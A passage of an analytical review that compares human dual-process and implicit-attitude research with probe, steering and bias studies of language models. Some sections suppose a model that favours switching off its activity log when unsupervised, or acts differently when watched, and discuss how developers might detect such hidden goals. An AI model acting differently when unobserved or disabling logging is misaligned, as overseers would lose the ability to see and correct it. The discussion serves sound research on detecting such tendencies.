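It also complicates the results on mood. Martorell and Bianchi averaged their probe scores over the model's own responses, which should exclude some of the user's feelings. But a response can be about the user's problems, so a fall in the wellbeing score might be partly due to the conversation turning to something sad.

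Researchers could adapt Blandfort and Pawar's control to probes by giving a second model a transcript of the first model's conversation and testing how well the second model's probe predicts the first model's self-reports. If the second model's probe did as well as the first model's own, the text alone could explain the agreement. Gilg and colleagues' comparison with a text encoder is a weaker version of this test.

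Another option is to train the probe on pairs of conversations in which the assistant and the user swap emotions, with the assistant calm and the user frightened in one and the reverse in the other. The probe could then succeed only by distinguishing the assistant's emotion from the user's. Even so, it might detect how the text portrays the assistant, which is not necessarily a state of the model producing the text.

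### What would make a representation the model's own

Nosek and Hansen's criterion is the easiest to apply to a model. A representation would be the model's own if it influences what the model does, whatever text it came from, and researchers can test for that influence by steering. But the model's representation of the sailor's fear also meets this criterion, because it affects what the model has him say next, so by this standard a model would have the emotions of everyone it writes about.

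A measure that counted only influence on the assistant's behaviour would still pick up other people's emotions, because a good reply to a frightened user should depend on the user's fear.

A second answer is that a state belongs to the model if it stays the same when the character changes. If a model favoured the same outcome whether it was playing a helpful assistant, a pirate or a tax adviser, its preference would not seem to depend on the role. Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction that also works for other personas, which is some evidence of structure shared between them.

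Characters can share a direction without sharing a preference, though. If the direction represents what the current character wants, it will work for both the pirate and the tax adviser even if they want opposite things. The criterion also excludes too much, because a goal that only the assistant had would not count as the model's own, even though nearly all users deal with the assistant.

Blandfort and Pawar's controls suggest a third answer, that a state or tendency is the model's own if it distinguishes this model from others. But people share many of their attitudes. Anyone could guess that a stranger prefers flowers to insects, and that preference is still real even though it is predictable. Similarly, a typical AI assistant might describe itself accurately by describing AI assistants in general. Failing the generic-subject control shows only that the model has no special knowledge of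 itself.

Of these answers, influence on the assistant's behaviour is the most useful to developers who want to know whether a model will undermine their oversight, because a tendency to switch off logging would be just as dangerous if every other model had it. When the evidence is a self-report, they also need to know whether it distinguishes this model from others. If almost any model would say "I would never switch off logging", the statement gives them little reason to think this model is safer than the rest.

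## Two kinds of mental process

Someone may also evaluate the same thing in two ways and mean both. Suppose a woman has had four good meals at a restaurant and a fifth that gave her food poisoning. If she has to react to the restaurant's name within half a second, the food poisoning may dominate her reaction. If she has a minute to think, she remembers the good meals and decides that the restaurant is fine.

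She has only one set of memories, but a quick reaction and a considered judgement use it differently. Psychologists who explain the gap between indirect and direct measures this way are claiming that two processes exist, which is weaker than claiming that two attitudes are stored. If she had two stored attitudes, her memory would contain both a negative and a positive evaluation of the restaurant even while she was thinking about something else. On the two-process account, her memory may not contain either, because she works out an evaluation whenever a task calls for one.

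### The associative-propositional model

The best-known theory of this kind is the associative-propositional evaluation model, which Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen published in 2006. In this model, encountering an object first activates associations in memory. The associations depend on the person's past and on the setting, so seeing a Black man in a church can activate different ones from seeing the same man on a street corner at night. Together, the active associations produce an immediate good or bad feeling. In *Unravelling Processes Underlying Evaluation*, Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2008) write that this activation occurs whether or not the person considers the associations true.

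At the next stage, the person turns the feeling into a proposition, a statement she judges to be true or false, such as "I dislike this man". She normally accepts it unless it conflicts with her other beliefs. She may also believe that Black people are a disadvantaged minority, and that it is wrong to dislike members of disadvantaged minorities. The three statements are inconsistent, so she has to reject one. She then reports whatever evaluation remains.

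In this model, indirect measures detect the feeling and direct measures detect the evaluation that the person still accepts. If she rejects "I dislike this man", only the indirect measure will show the dislike, but if she decides instead that Black people are not disadvantaged, both measures will. Two people with the same feeling can therefore give different reports without either hiding anything. The MODE model would instead attribute the difference to how much each person corrected their answer.

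The model makes different predictions for different kinds of experiment:

| What the experiment does | Indirect measure | Direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs an unfamiliar object repeatedly with pleasant pictures | Changes | Changes too, if people accept the new feeling |
| Does the same, but gives people a reason to distrust the feeling | Changes | Stays the same |
| Gives people a reason to accept or reject a feeling they already have | Stays the same | Changes |
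| Persuades people of something new, which they think over | Changes | Changes |

Some experiments fit the third row well. In 2004 Gawronski and Fritz Strack asked students to write essays against their own opinions. Students who felt free to refuse reported opinions closer to their essays afterward, presumably because they needed to justify having written them. Their scores on an indirect measure did not change.

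The model can also explain why it is hard to argue oneself out of a stereotype. To reject a statement, a person first has to think about it, and that activates the association. In 2008 Gawronski and colleagues had people practise answering "no" to stereotypes, and their automatic reactions became more stereotyped. Practice in answering "yes" to counter-stereotypes made those reactions less stereotyped.

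The table also shows that the model allows every result except no change at all. This is a weakness because an experiment can only test the model if the researchers decide beforehand which stage their treatment will affect.

### Beliefs that come to mind automatically

Jan De Houwer, a psychologist at Ghent University, disputes the first stage. He argues that people can form and recall beliefs without effort, so a fast response may express a belief rather than an association. An association between a drug and headaches has only a strength, while a proposition also specifies how the two are related, so it can distinguish a drug that causes headaches from one that cures them.

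The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that implicit biases are beliefs with this kind of structure. Some of his evidence comes from a 2005 study by Gawronski and colleagues, in which people reacted positively on an indirect measure to strangers who were disliked by a man they disliked. Two negative associations should have made the strangers seem worse, but people responded as if they had reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. This only happened when they already disliked the man before learning whom he disliked, so they may have drawn the conclusion once, while learning, and stored a simple positive association with the stranger.

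In *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, a comment on the 2006 paper, Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch question whether the two processes differ in kind. They describe propositions as associations in which the order of the elements matters. For example, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" link the same concepts in a different order.

In experiments published in 2006, Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji tested whether words alone could change IAT scores. They told participants about two imaginary groups, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants only had to suppose that one group was good and the other bad, while others learned about the groups in more detail. Both methods readily produced a preference on the IAT. A process that learned only from repeated pairings should not respond so quickly to a supposition.

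The rest of the study favours the associative-propositional model. Once participants had a preference, the experimenters tried to reverse it by the same two methods. Participants' reported preferences switched, but their IAT preferences largely stayed the same.

Beliefs can also affect the IAT in Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model. They propose that thinking about a statement activates its concepts and may link them in memory, and that a later correction does not remove the link. De Houwer could answer that the first belief also remains in memory and comes to mind faster than its correction. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

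Other researchers have therefore varied the relation between two things while keeping the pairing the same. In 2013 Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan showed participants creatures that started or stopped a pleasant or unpleasant sound. Participants said they liked the creatures that stopped the unpleasant sound, but their IAT scores depended mainly on which sound a creature had appeared with.

This pattern does not always hold. In 2017 Xiaoqing Hu, Gawronski and Robert Balas paired drugs with health conditions that the drugs either caused or prevented. When participants learned whether a drug caused or prevented its condition before they saw the pairings, the information affected only their direct ratings, but when it appeared with each pairing, it affected the indirect measure as well. Hu and colleagues wrote that both theories could accommodate their results but that the propositional one explained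 them more simply, even though one of them had proposed the associative-propositional model.

Indirect measures evidently respond to beliefs, but they seem to lag when beliefs change, and they seem not to reflect relations that people learn separately from the pairings. This is some evidence for a real difference in how people respond to the two kinds of measure, but not for a process that uses associations alone.

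### Predicting different kinds of behaviour

If two processes also guide what people do, indirect measures should better predict spontaneous behaviour, such as how far a person sits from someone else, and direct measures should better predict deliberate decisions.

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports on topics from race to consumer brands. Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) correlated at .27 on average with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses, compared with .36 for self-reports. For behaviour towards Black and White people, IAT scores correlated more strongly than self-reports did (.24 against .12).

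Frederick Oswald and colleagues found weaker relationships in a 2013 analysis that covered only race and ethnicity but included a broader set of results. The IAT's average correlation was about .15 for race and .12 for ethnicity, and it predicted behaviour no better than simple self-reports. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied that many of the added results were for outcomes that no theory predicted would correlate with the IAT. This is fair, but researchers who choose which outcomes count after the results are in could make the IAT look better than it is.

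The largest of these meta-analyses, by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues in 2019, covered 217 reports and 36,071 participants. Each measure weakly predicted behaviour towards social groups when the other was held constant, with coefficients of .14 for the IAT and .11 for self-report. Feraco's simulation showed that two noisy measures of a single attitude can produce the same result.

The IAT predicted behaviour about equally well whether or not people could easily control that behaviour, which is more damaging to the two-process view. The evidence is rough because most of the studies were far too small and their results depended heavily on their methods. The average correlation was .37 in studies with the most favourable combination of methods and .02 in those with the least favourable. Such variation could hide a modest effect of control, but the finding gives little support to a clean division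 between spontaneous and deliberate behaviour.

Experiments that change indirect scores don't provide much support either. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 such studies and found that changes in indirect measures did not lead to changes in self-reports or behaviour, although the associative-propositional model predicts that a new feeling will usually affect what people report. Most of the changes in indirect scores were small, though, so any effects on self-reports or behaviour would have been hard to detect.

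### Implicit and self-attributed motives

The research on humans that comes closest to goals is about motives. In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished implicit motives, which researchers infer from stories people make up, from self-attributed motives, which people report on questionnaires. To measure the implicit need for achievement, psychologists show people pictures, ask them to make up a story about each, and count themes such as trying to do something better than others. To measure the self-attributed need, they use a questionnaire to ask people directly how much they value success.

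The two kinds of measure are correlated only weakly. In 2014, Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss combined 56 samples with a total of 6,151 participants and found an average correlation of .13. Random error only partly explains why the correlation is so low. If both measures had a reliability of .6, for instance, correcting for this error would raise the correlation to about .22.

Payne and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that stories and questionnaires are too different in form. Schultheiss and colleagues tested this in 2009 with a questionnaire about the same pictures that people wrote stories about. The answers still barely correlated with the stories, so matching the two measures more closely did not have the large effect it had for racial attitudes.

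McClelland and colleagues thought that implicit motives come from pleasure in an activity and affect what people do over months or years when nobody tells them what to aim for. They thought that self-attributed motives come from people's ideas about themselves and affect choices in which someone has made the expectations explicit. William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis found a similar pattern for achievement. Story measures predicted outcomes such as career success especially well when the task itself was rewarding, and questionnaires predicted outcomes such as school performance especially well when there were outside incentives.

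This is better evidence for a division of behaviour than the IAT has produced. For a language model, the equivalent would be to compare the goals it reports with the outcomes it tends to bring about over long tasks with loose instructions. A goal should be visible in those outcomes. But a gap between reported goals and outcomes would not by itself establish two processes, because the model might have one weak tendency that a clear question or instruction easily outweighs.

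### Word-association tests in language models

Most attempts to find two kinds of process in language models have adapted the IAT. The word-pairing task that Morehouse and colleagues describe comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They began with models that do well on ordinary tests of bias. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered that it had too little information on 98% of ambiguous questions about social groups. The researchers then gave the models the word-pairing task and calculated a score:

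bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1

In one example, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". Five of the seven subjects it labelled "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were sciences. The association score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In another example, GPT-4 paired every pleasant word with "white" and every unpleasant word with "black", which gives a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics.

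They also tested whether the scores predicted decisions. GPT-4 completed a word test and then made a related choice, such as which of two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, Julia and Ben should each lead. Each one-point increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But both tasks were in one prompt, so GPT-4's word pairings were still in its context when it made the choice. It may have been continuing a pattern, like the models whose answers about sycophancy predicted their behaviour only in the same session.

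More realistic tasks can also give different results. Morehouse and colleagues contrast models' strong links between occupations and gendered names with résumé research in which models rated comparable male and female candidates equally.

The word task is indirect, but its answers are not necessarily automatic. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with human IAT scores, which depend on response times.

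In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) used a similar test of altruism, in which 24 models sorted words such as "generous" and "selfish" under "other-interest" or "self-interest". Andric concedes more plainly that the scores measure explicit semantic associations. A model that knows what "selfish" means can sort it correctly regardless of how selfishly it would act. The average score was 0.87 out of 1, and the scores correlated at only .22 with choices between helping oneself and helping others (95% interval from −.19 to .57). About four in ten models scored above 0.9, which left little variation that could predict their choices.

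### Stereotype scores and model size

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared indirect and direct tests more systematically. In the indirect test, a model chose names from a list to fill two blanks, one next to a good attribute and one next to a bad one. In the direct test, it rated its agreement with a sentence that stated the stereotype. Among Llama models without post-training, larger ones scored higher on the indirect test and lower on the direct one, with scores of about 0.72 and 0.03 at 405 billion parameters. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on human preferences, the direct scores fell greatly but the indirect ones stayed roughly stable.

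This looks like a growing split between two processes, but the two tests have different neutral points. A model with no stereotypes should score 0 on the direct test. On the indirect test, a model that picked two names at random from five White and five Black ones would produce the stereotype 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), or 50% of the time if it always picked one name from each group. The six finished models scored between 0.27 and 0.46 on race, so they may not have stereotyped by race at all. Their scores for gender and occupation, from 0.73 to 1.00, are well above both of those rates.

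### Counting reasoning tokens

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) uses a measure closer to response times. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in those steps roughly measures effort. In one example, Lee and Lai told each model always to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, then asked which category "Steve" belonged to. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. Extra tokens under the reversed rule would correspond to slower responses on an IAT.

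They ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant on nine tests. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more tokens in that case on most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on the tests of flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people. On the race and gender tests, it used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

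Claude refused 21% of requests, mostly ones that matched the stereotype, while o3-mini refused far fewer, mostly ones that went against it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because they tended to be long.

The comparison with response times is weak. People taking an IAT have to respond as fast as they can, so a delay suggests that an association interfered with their response. The models did not have to respond quickly. Lee and Lai measured the length of a deliberation, which belongs to the second stage of the associative-propositional model.

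The task also differs from a human IAT, in which men's names and family words merely share a key. Here the model has to answer that Steve belongs to the family category, and it may use extra tokens to check that it has read such an odd instruction correctly. Those tokens would show that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that the stereotype affects its decisions.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

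A better test of the two-process view compares a model's immediate answers with those it gives after reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026) ran this comparison in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, using Bai and colleagues' word task with 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each.

| Model | Bias score, answering at once | Bias score, reasoning first |
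|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the clearest because the same model answered with reasoning on and off. The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so something other than reasoning could explain the drop. The opportunity to deliberate seems to matter for Claude, much as it does for people in the MODE model. But Gemini's and Llama's scores hardly changed, so reasoning does not have this effect in every model.

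Apsel and Jones then used words such as "cause", which usually appears alongside bad things, and "restore", which usually appears alongside good ones. People rate these words as neutral but associate them with good or bad things on indirect tests. Reasoning did not significantly change the models' scores for these words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values from post-training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause".

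The reasoning may also have had nothing to correct. Apsel and Jones checked that the models gave the two sets of words similar ratings, but they had only eight words. Claude's ratings differed by 2.78 standard errors, which is not significant with so few words, but the difference could still be real. If a model openly rates "restore" as more pleasant than "cause", its indirect score does not conflict with its direct one.

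Reasoning could also reduce bias by letting the model recognise the test. In Lee and Lai's study, about 16% of the analysed reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the IAT. Once a model has identified the word task as a test for bias, the task is no longer very indirect, and a lower score may reflect the same kind of answer the model would give to an open question.

### Whether "black" means a race or a colour

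In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) searched a model's activations for the source of the gap. They first compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. With direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". With indirect prompts, they asked it to match the words itself.

| Test | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased result |
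|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the biased statement | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues concluded that the finished model treats "black" and "white" as colours unless the context is clearly about race. If it does not represent race, nothing would lead it to avoid a racial stereotype. This could explain why post-training seems to have strengthened the association while teaching the model to reject the stereotype when asked about it. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the finished model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, nearly the same as with no explanation.

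They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task and inserted them in place of a masked word in another prompt, which asked whether the word referred to race or colour. They calculated how much more the inserted activations raised the probability of "color" than that of "race". In the finished model, the result was 0.188 for the ordinary matching task, 0.189 when the prompt said that the words were colours, and −0.345 for names. In the model before post-training, all three were close to zero.

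Sun and colleagues also tried to make the finished 8B model represent race. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the matching task reduced biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the early layers on examples in which the two words referred to race reduced them to 42.3%.

Both results fit their explanation, but any disruption that made the matches more random would also move the figure towards 50%. The training examples also included statements about discrimination, so besides learning what the two words meant, the model could have learned to be more careful about race.

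The choice of model is another problem. Even after post-training, Llama 3 8B agreed with 61.1% of the biased statements in the direct test. It therefore did not show the low explicit bias that made the 70B model's results puzzling, and the cause might be different in the larger model.

If Sun and colleagues are right, their two tests disagree because one is about race and the other is mostly about colour, so a single process could produce both answers. Schimmack similarly suggested that the race IAT in people may partly measure reactions to the colours black and white.

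### One forward pass, two readings

These studies all used a model's behaviour as the indirect measure. The two-process explanation is harder to apply to a probe, because researchers can get the probe score and the self-report from the same forward pass, which is one run through the model's layers that produces one token. Wu and Shi did this with Gemma, reading both the probe score and the rating at the token just before the answer.

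Suppose a model is about to rate its happiness with a digit. After the last layer, the model takes a weighted sum of its activations for every possible next token, then converts the sums into probabilities. If h is the vector it uses at this point, the log-odds of an 8 over a 2 are usually

log(p(8) / p(2)) = (u₈ − u₂) · h

where u₈ and u₂ are the model's weights for the two digits. This has the same form as a logistic probe. The self-report is therefore another linear reading of the activations, but its weights come from the model's training and not from a researcher.

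Two readings of one vector can easily disagree. Suppose h has two entries, (−2, 3). If the probe's weights are (1, 0), its score is −2, which suggests unhappiness. If u₈ − u₂ is (0, 1), the log-odds are 3, so the model is about 20 times as likely to print an 8 as a 2. Both results come from the same calculation, so the disagreement doesn't require a quick process and a slow one.

This also weakens a kind of evidence that psychologists value. They often infer separate processes when one treatment changes only the indirect measure and another changes only the direct one. In the example, adding (1, 0) to h would change only the probe score, and adding (0, 1) would change only the log-odds. Such a pair of changes exists for any two readings of the same vector, unless their weights point along the same line. Steering a model this way would therefore show only that the probe and the report use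 different directions.

Probes usually read an earlier layer, so something like the two stages of the associative-propositional model could still occur within one forward pass. An early layer might represent a task as unpleasant, and later layers might replace this evaluation before the model gives its rating. To show that this happens, researchers would have to find that the early evaluation affects the report and that particular later layers reverse its effect, because a disagreement between one probe and one rating is not enough evidence.

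The two-process explanation is more plausible when a model reasons in writing before it reports. Hundreds of forward passes may then separate the question from the rating, and each can use what the model has already written. Researchers could read the probe at the end of the question, then ask for an immediate rating in one copy of the conversation and a rating after reasoning in another. If the immediate rating agreed with the probe and the later one did not, the reasoning would probably have caused the gap. A gap already present in the immediate rating would need another explanation. Martorell and Bianchi's models gave their ratings without reasoning first, so written reasoning cannot explain why those ratings rose while the probe scores fell.

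## Two stored attitudes, and two goals in one model

A quick reaction and a considered judgement can draw on the same memories, so two processes do not require two attitudes. But according to the dual-attitudes theory, which Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed in *A Model of Dual Attitudes* (2000), a person can store two attitudes toward the same thing. Most theories had assumed that a new attitude replaces the old one. Wilson and his colleagues argued that the new attitude may only override the old one, which stays in memory.

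Suppose a man grows up in a family that thinks dogs are dirty, but he comes to like dogs as an adult. If someone asks, he says he likes them. But when a strange dog runs up to him, he may pull his hand away before he has time to think.

The theory has five main claims:

- A person can have two different evaluations of the same thing in memory, one implicit and one explicit.
- The implicit attitude comes to mind automatically, while retrieving the explicit one takes some effort.
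- People who retrieve the explicit attitude report that one. People who lack the time or motivation to retrieve it report the implicit one.
- The implicit attitude still affects responses that people cannot control or do not try to control, such as how close they sit to someone.
- Explicit attitudes change fairly easily, but implicit ones change slowly, like old habits.

If the last claim is right, studies that used only questionnaires may have exaggerated how easily people change their attitudes. The experiment on the imaginary Niffites and Luupites fits this claim, because participants' reported preferences switched while their IAT preferences largely stayed the same.

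The MODE model shares most of the dual-attitudes theory's other predictions. Both predict that people's answers will match their indirect scores better when they answer in a hurry. In MODE, this is because they have no time to correct their automatic evaluation, and in the dual-attitudes theory, it is because they have no time to retrieve a second one. According to MODE, people with more time may simply give the answer they think they should give, whereas according to the dual-attitudes theory they give a second evaluation, which they sincerely hold. To tell the theories apart, a psychologist would have to show that the second evaluation is in memory even when the person isn't using it.

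The metacognitive model, which Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Kenneth DeMarree published in 2007, falls between these theories. In this model, a person can link one object to both a good and a bad evaluation and mark one of them as false. A former smoker might still link cigarettes to pleasure but mark that link as wrong. In a quick test, the pleasure may come to mind without the mark. The model includes two stored evaluations but does not require separate implicit and explicit stores.

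### Flashed words and described behaviour

In *Of Two Minds*, Rydell and colleagues (2006) tried to give people two opposite attitudes to the same man, Bob, at the same time. On each trial, a pleasant or unpleasant word flashed for about 25 milliseconds, too briefly to read consciously. Participants then saw Bob's photograph, followed by a description of something he might have done. They guessed whether the behaviour was typical of Bob, and feedback gradually taught them what he was like.

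For some participants, the feedback showed that Bob was a good person, but the flashed words were unpleasant. They then rated him and took an IAT. The second half of the experiment reversed both kinds of information, and participants completed the measures again.

| | Flashed words | Bob's behaviour | Ratings of Bob | IAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Unpleasant | Good | Positive | Negative |
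| Second half | Pleasant | Bad | Negative | Positive |

The ratings followed the behaviour and the IAT followed the flashed words. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, because the same change moved the two measures in opposite directions. Random error cannot explain it, since noise would weaken an effect rather than reverse it. A wish to give socially acceptable answers probably doesn't explain it either, because participants had no obvious reason to hide a dislike of Bob.

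Psychologists came to regard the result as some of the strongest evidence for dual-process theories. But in 2018 Heycke, Gehrmann and colleagues reported two replications whose methods they had registered before collecting the data. The implicit measures did not follow the flashed words in either replication.

These failures greatly weaken the case, because the flashed words were supposed to make the IAT scores differ from the ratings. They don't refute the dual-attitudes theory itself, since Wilson and colleagues were mainly concerned with old attitudes that survive a change of mind, and these could come from years of ordinary experience. But the theory has lost its clearest demonstration that people can form opposite implicit and explicit attitudes to the same person.

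### Whether behaviour can show how many attitudes are stored

Greenwald and Nosek (2008), in *Attitudinal Dissociation*, argue that no behavioural evidence, not even a reliable double dissociation, can show whether a person has one stored attitude or two. They begin with three patterns that psychologists might take as signs of two attitudes, and compare a topic that shows all three with one that shows none.

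| | Young and old people | Bush and Kerry, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,653 | 8,529 |
| Correlation between IAT and self-report | .16 | .73 |
| Gap between the two averages, in standard deviations | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Relationship with a third variable | Older participants reported less preference for the young (r = −.19), but their IAT scores were no different (r = −.01) | Both measures had nearly the same relationship with education |

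Each pattern on the left has other possible explanations. For example, older people might avoid the ends of rating scales, which would make their reported preferences look weaker. Greenwald and Nosek doubt this, because younger people's answers weren't extreme either, and because people approaching old age have good reason to view it more favorably. But the data alone don't rule out this explanation.

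A claim of two attitudes also needs two kinds of evidence that are in tension. The measures must behave differently enough to reflect different things, but there must also be evidence that each one measures an attitude. If the IAT were unrelated to every other sign of liking or disliking, its disagreement with self-reports would not be evidence about attitudes.

Greenwald and Nosek use two comparisons to show why even good evidence of this kind would not be enough. Ice and steam behave very differently, but both consist of the same molecules at different temperatures and pressures. One stored attitude could likewise produce different results under different conditions. Conversely, a woman's estimate of her brother's attitude could correlate strongly with his IAT score, even though the two measures come from different brains. A high correlation, such as the .73 for Bush and Kerry, therefore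 does not prove that there is only one attitude.

Some psychologists are more optimistic. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that if two measures both rise with a single underlying quantity, a change in that quantity can't raise one and lower the other. When two measures rise together in some conditions and move in opposite directions in others, more than one process must be involved. The original result with Bob would have met this standard, because ratings and IAT scores usually rise together. Greenwald and Nosek reply that two processes could still work on one stored representation.

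Their argument is correct, but it depends on how much a theorist is willing to add to a one-attitude account. To explain the original result with one stored attitude, a theorist would need one process that used only the flashed words for the IAT and another that used only the behaviour for the ratings. The single store would then contain two separate bodies of information with opposite implications for Bob, so calling it one attitude would be little more than a choice of terminology.

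Greenwald and Nosek's clearest example of separate storage is a patient whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected to control epilepsy. A word shown on the left of a screen reaches the right hemisphere, so the patient can pick it out of a list with the left hand but not the right. This behaviour is a double dissociation, but it is such convincing evidence of separate storage mainly because we know that surgeons cut the connection. Psychologists don't have comparable knowledge of how attitudes are stored. Researchers can examine and change a language model's internals, so they may have a better chance of finding out whether it has separate stores.

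### What two goals would require

The equivalent of dual attitudes in a model would be two goals that value the same outcome differently. For instance, the model might favour leaving its activity log on because that helps its supervisors, and favour turning it off because that makes tasks easier to finish. A model that likes mathematics and dislikes spreadsheets does not have dual attitudes, just as a person who likes tea and dislikes coffee does not, because the two preferences are about different things.

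Researchers who suspected this would first need to find separate representations of the two goals. Two probes that gave different scores would not be enough, because a model also represents the aims of users and fictional characters. Each representation would also have to affect the model's behavior in a range of situations, not only the one where researchers found it. Finally, researchers should be able to change one goal without changing the other. Otherwise the model might have a single goal that it expresses differently in different situations.

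Steering makes the effect on behaviour much easier to test in a language model than in a person. But it usually lasts only as long as a response or a conversation, while the dual-attitudes theory is about what stays in memory. In a language model, lasting preferences are in the weights, so testing whether one goal can change without the other requires further training. Suppose a model values leaving the log on at +2 when it is supervised and −1 when it is not. It could have stored two values. Or it could have stored only the +2 and subtract 3 when nobody is supervising it. These two models would behave identically. The difference might appear if developers trained the model, in supervised cases only, until the +2 fell to 0:

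| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2 | −1 |
| After training, if the model stored two values | 0 | −1 |
| After training, if it stored one value and subtracts 3 | 0 | −3 |

Training might also change how much the model subtracts, so one such result would not be decisive. Developers who corrected the behaviour they could see would still have good reason to run the test, to find out whether the behaviour they couldn't see had also changed.

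### One preference direction under several personas

Personas are an obvious place to look for more than one set of goals. Gilg and colleagues trained their preference probe on choices Gemma made as the default assistant, without a persona prompt. They then tested the probe while Gemma played other characters, including Damien Kross, whose prompt describes him as enjoying cruelty for its own sake.

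They took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They put a finished response to each request into the conversation as though Gemma had written it, and read the probe at the end of the response. They did the same with their text-encoder baseline, which they had fitted to the same preferences.

| Persona | Preference probe, harmful minus harmless | Text encoder, harmful minus harmless |
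|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Damien Kross | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The content was the same for both personas, so the preference probe does more than detect harmful content. The encoder's difference also shrank by about two-thirds, presumably because its input included the persona prompt, but it did not change sign.

This is good evidence that the direction represents something like "favoured by the current character", although the result is less general than it looks in the table. The clean reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. On Qwen-3.5-122B, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the difference shrank towards zero but did not change sign. The encoder's score on true and false statements also changed sign when the prompt told the model to lie, so a reversal is not unique to the preference probe.

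Gilg and colleagues also measured each persona's preferences from its own choices. Kross's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −.15, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have had a similar correlation with Kross's. The assistant's probe instead correlated with Kross's preferences at .24, which is positive but explains only about 6% of the variance. The researchers trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

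Steering had a stronger effect. When the researchers added the assistant's preference direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, the six other personas chose the boosted task about 95% of the time on average, compared with 5% when the signs were reversed. Steering even made Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction does not simply make Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely.

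Gemma's personas may therefore share a preference direction without sharing preferences. One mechanism would then represent different preferences, which is nearly the opposite of storing two goals separately. The cruelty also came from the prompt, so it shows that Gemma can represent cruel preferences but not that it already had them.

### Whether the assistant's preferences remain underneath

The dual-attitudes theory suggests that a persona may only override the assistant, in which case the assistant's preferences should still be present while Gemma plays someone else. Some writers about language models have a related idea, that a single agent underlies all the characters a model plays.

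Gilg and colleagues tested this with the six personas other than the assistant. They trained a probe on one persona, such as the mathematician, and applied it while Gemma played another, such as Kross. After controlling for the active persona's preferences, they found that the probe's predictions correlated at .67 with the preferences of the persona used in training, and at only .29 with the assistant's.

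The researchers then also controlled for the training persona and compared what was left with each remaining persona's preferences. The mathematician's preferences matched best and the assistant's came second, about level with those of two other personas. If the assistant's preferences were always present beneath those of the other personas, they should have stood out.

This counts against a permanent assistant beneath Gemma's personas, but only in the activations that these probes can read. A probe trained on the mathematician may score a geometry problem highly just because it contains geometry, whoever Gemma is playing, so the .67 is not enough to show that the mathematician's preferences persist while Gemma plays Kross.

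Changing a model's weights is closer to a lasting change of attitude than prompting it is. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to behave like a sadist. The retrained model chose harmful tasks 78% of the time. The original model's preference probe predicted that model's choices well (r = .94) but not the retrained model's (r = −.10). A probe trained on the retrained model predicted its choices well (r = .71) but not the original's (r = .05).

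The sadist might represent its preferences separately from the assistant's, or training might have moved the same representation to another direction. The difference could also come from the choice of model, since the usual transfer between personas was found in Gemma. In any case, a comparison between two versions of a model doesn't show that one model has two goals.

Testing the dual-attitudes theory requires a different comparison, between the original probe's scores inside the sadist and the *original* model's preferences. The −.10 compares those scores with the sadist's new preferences. A high correlation with the original preferences would suggest that they were still readable after the new ones had taken over. But the sadist might only have kept its knowledge of what assistants tend to like, so researchers would also have to steer along the old direction to see whether the old choices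 came back.

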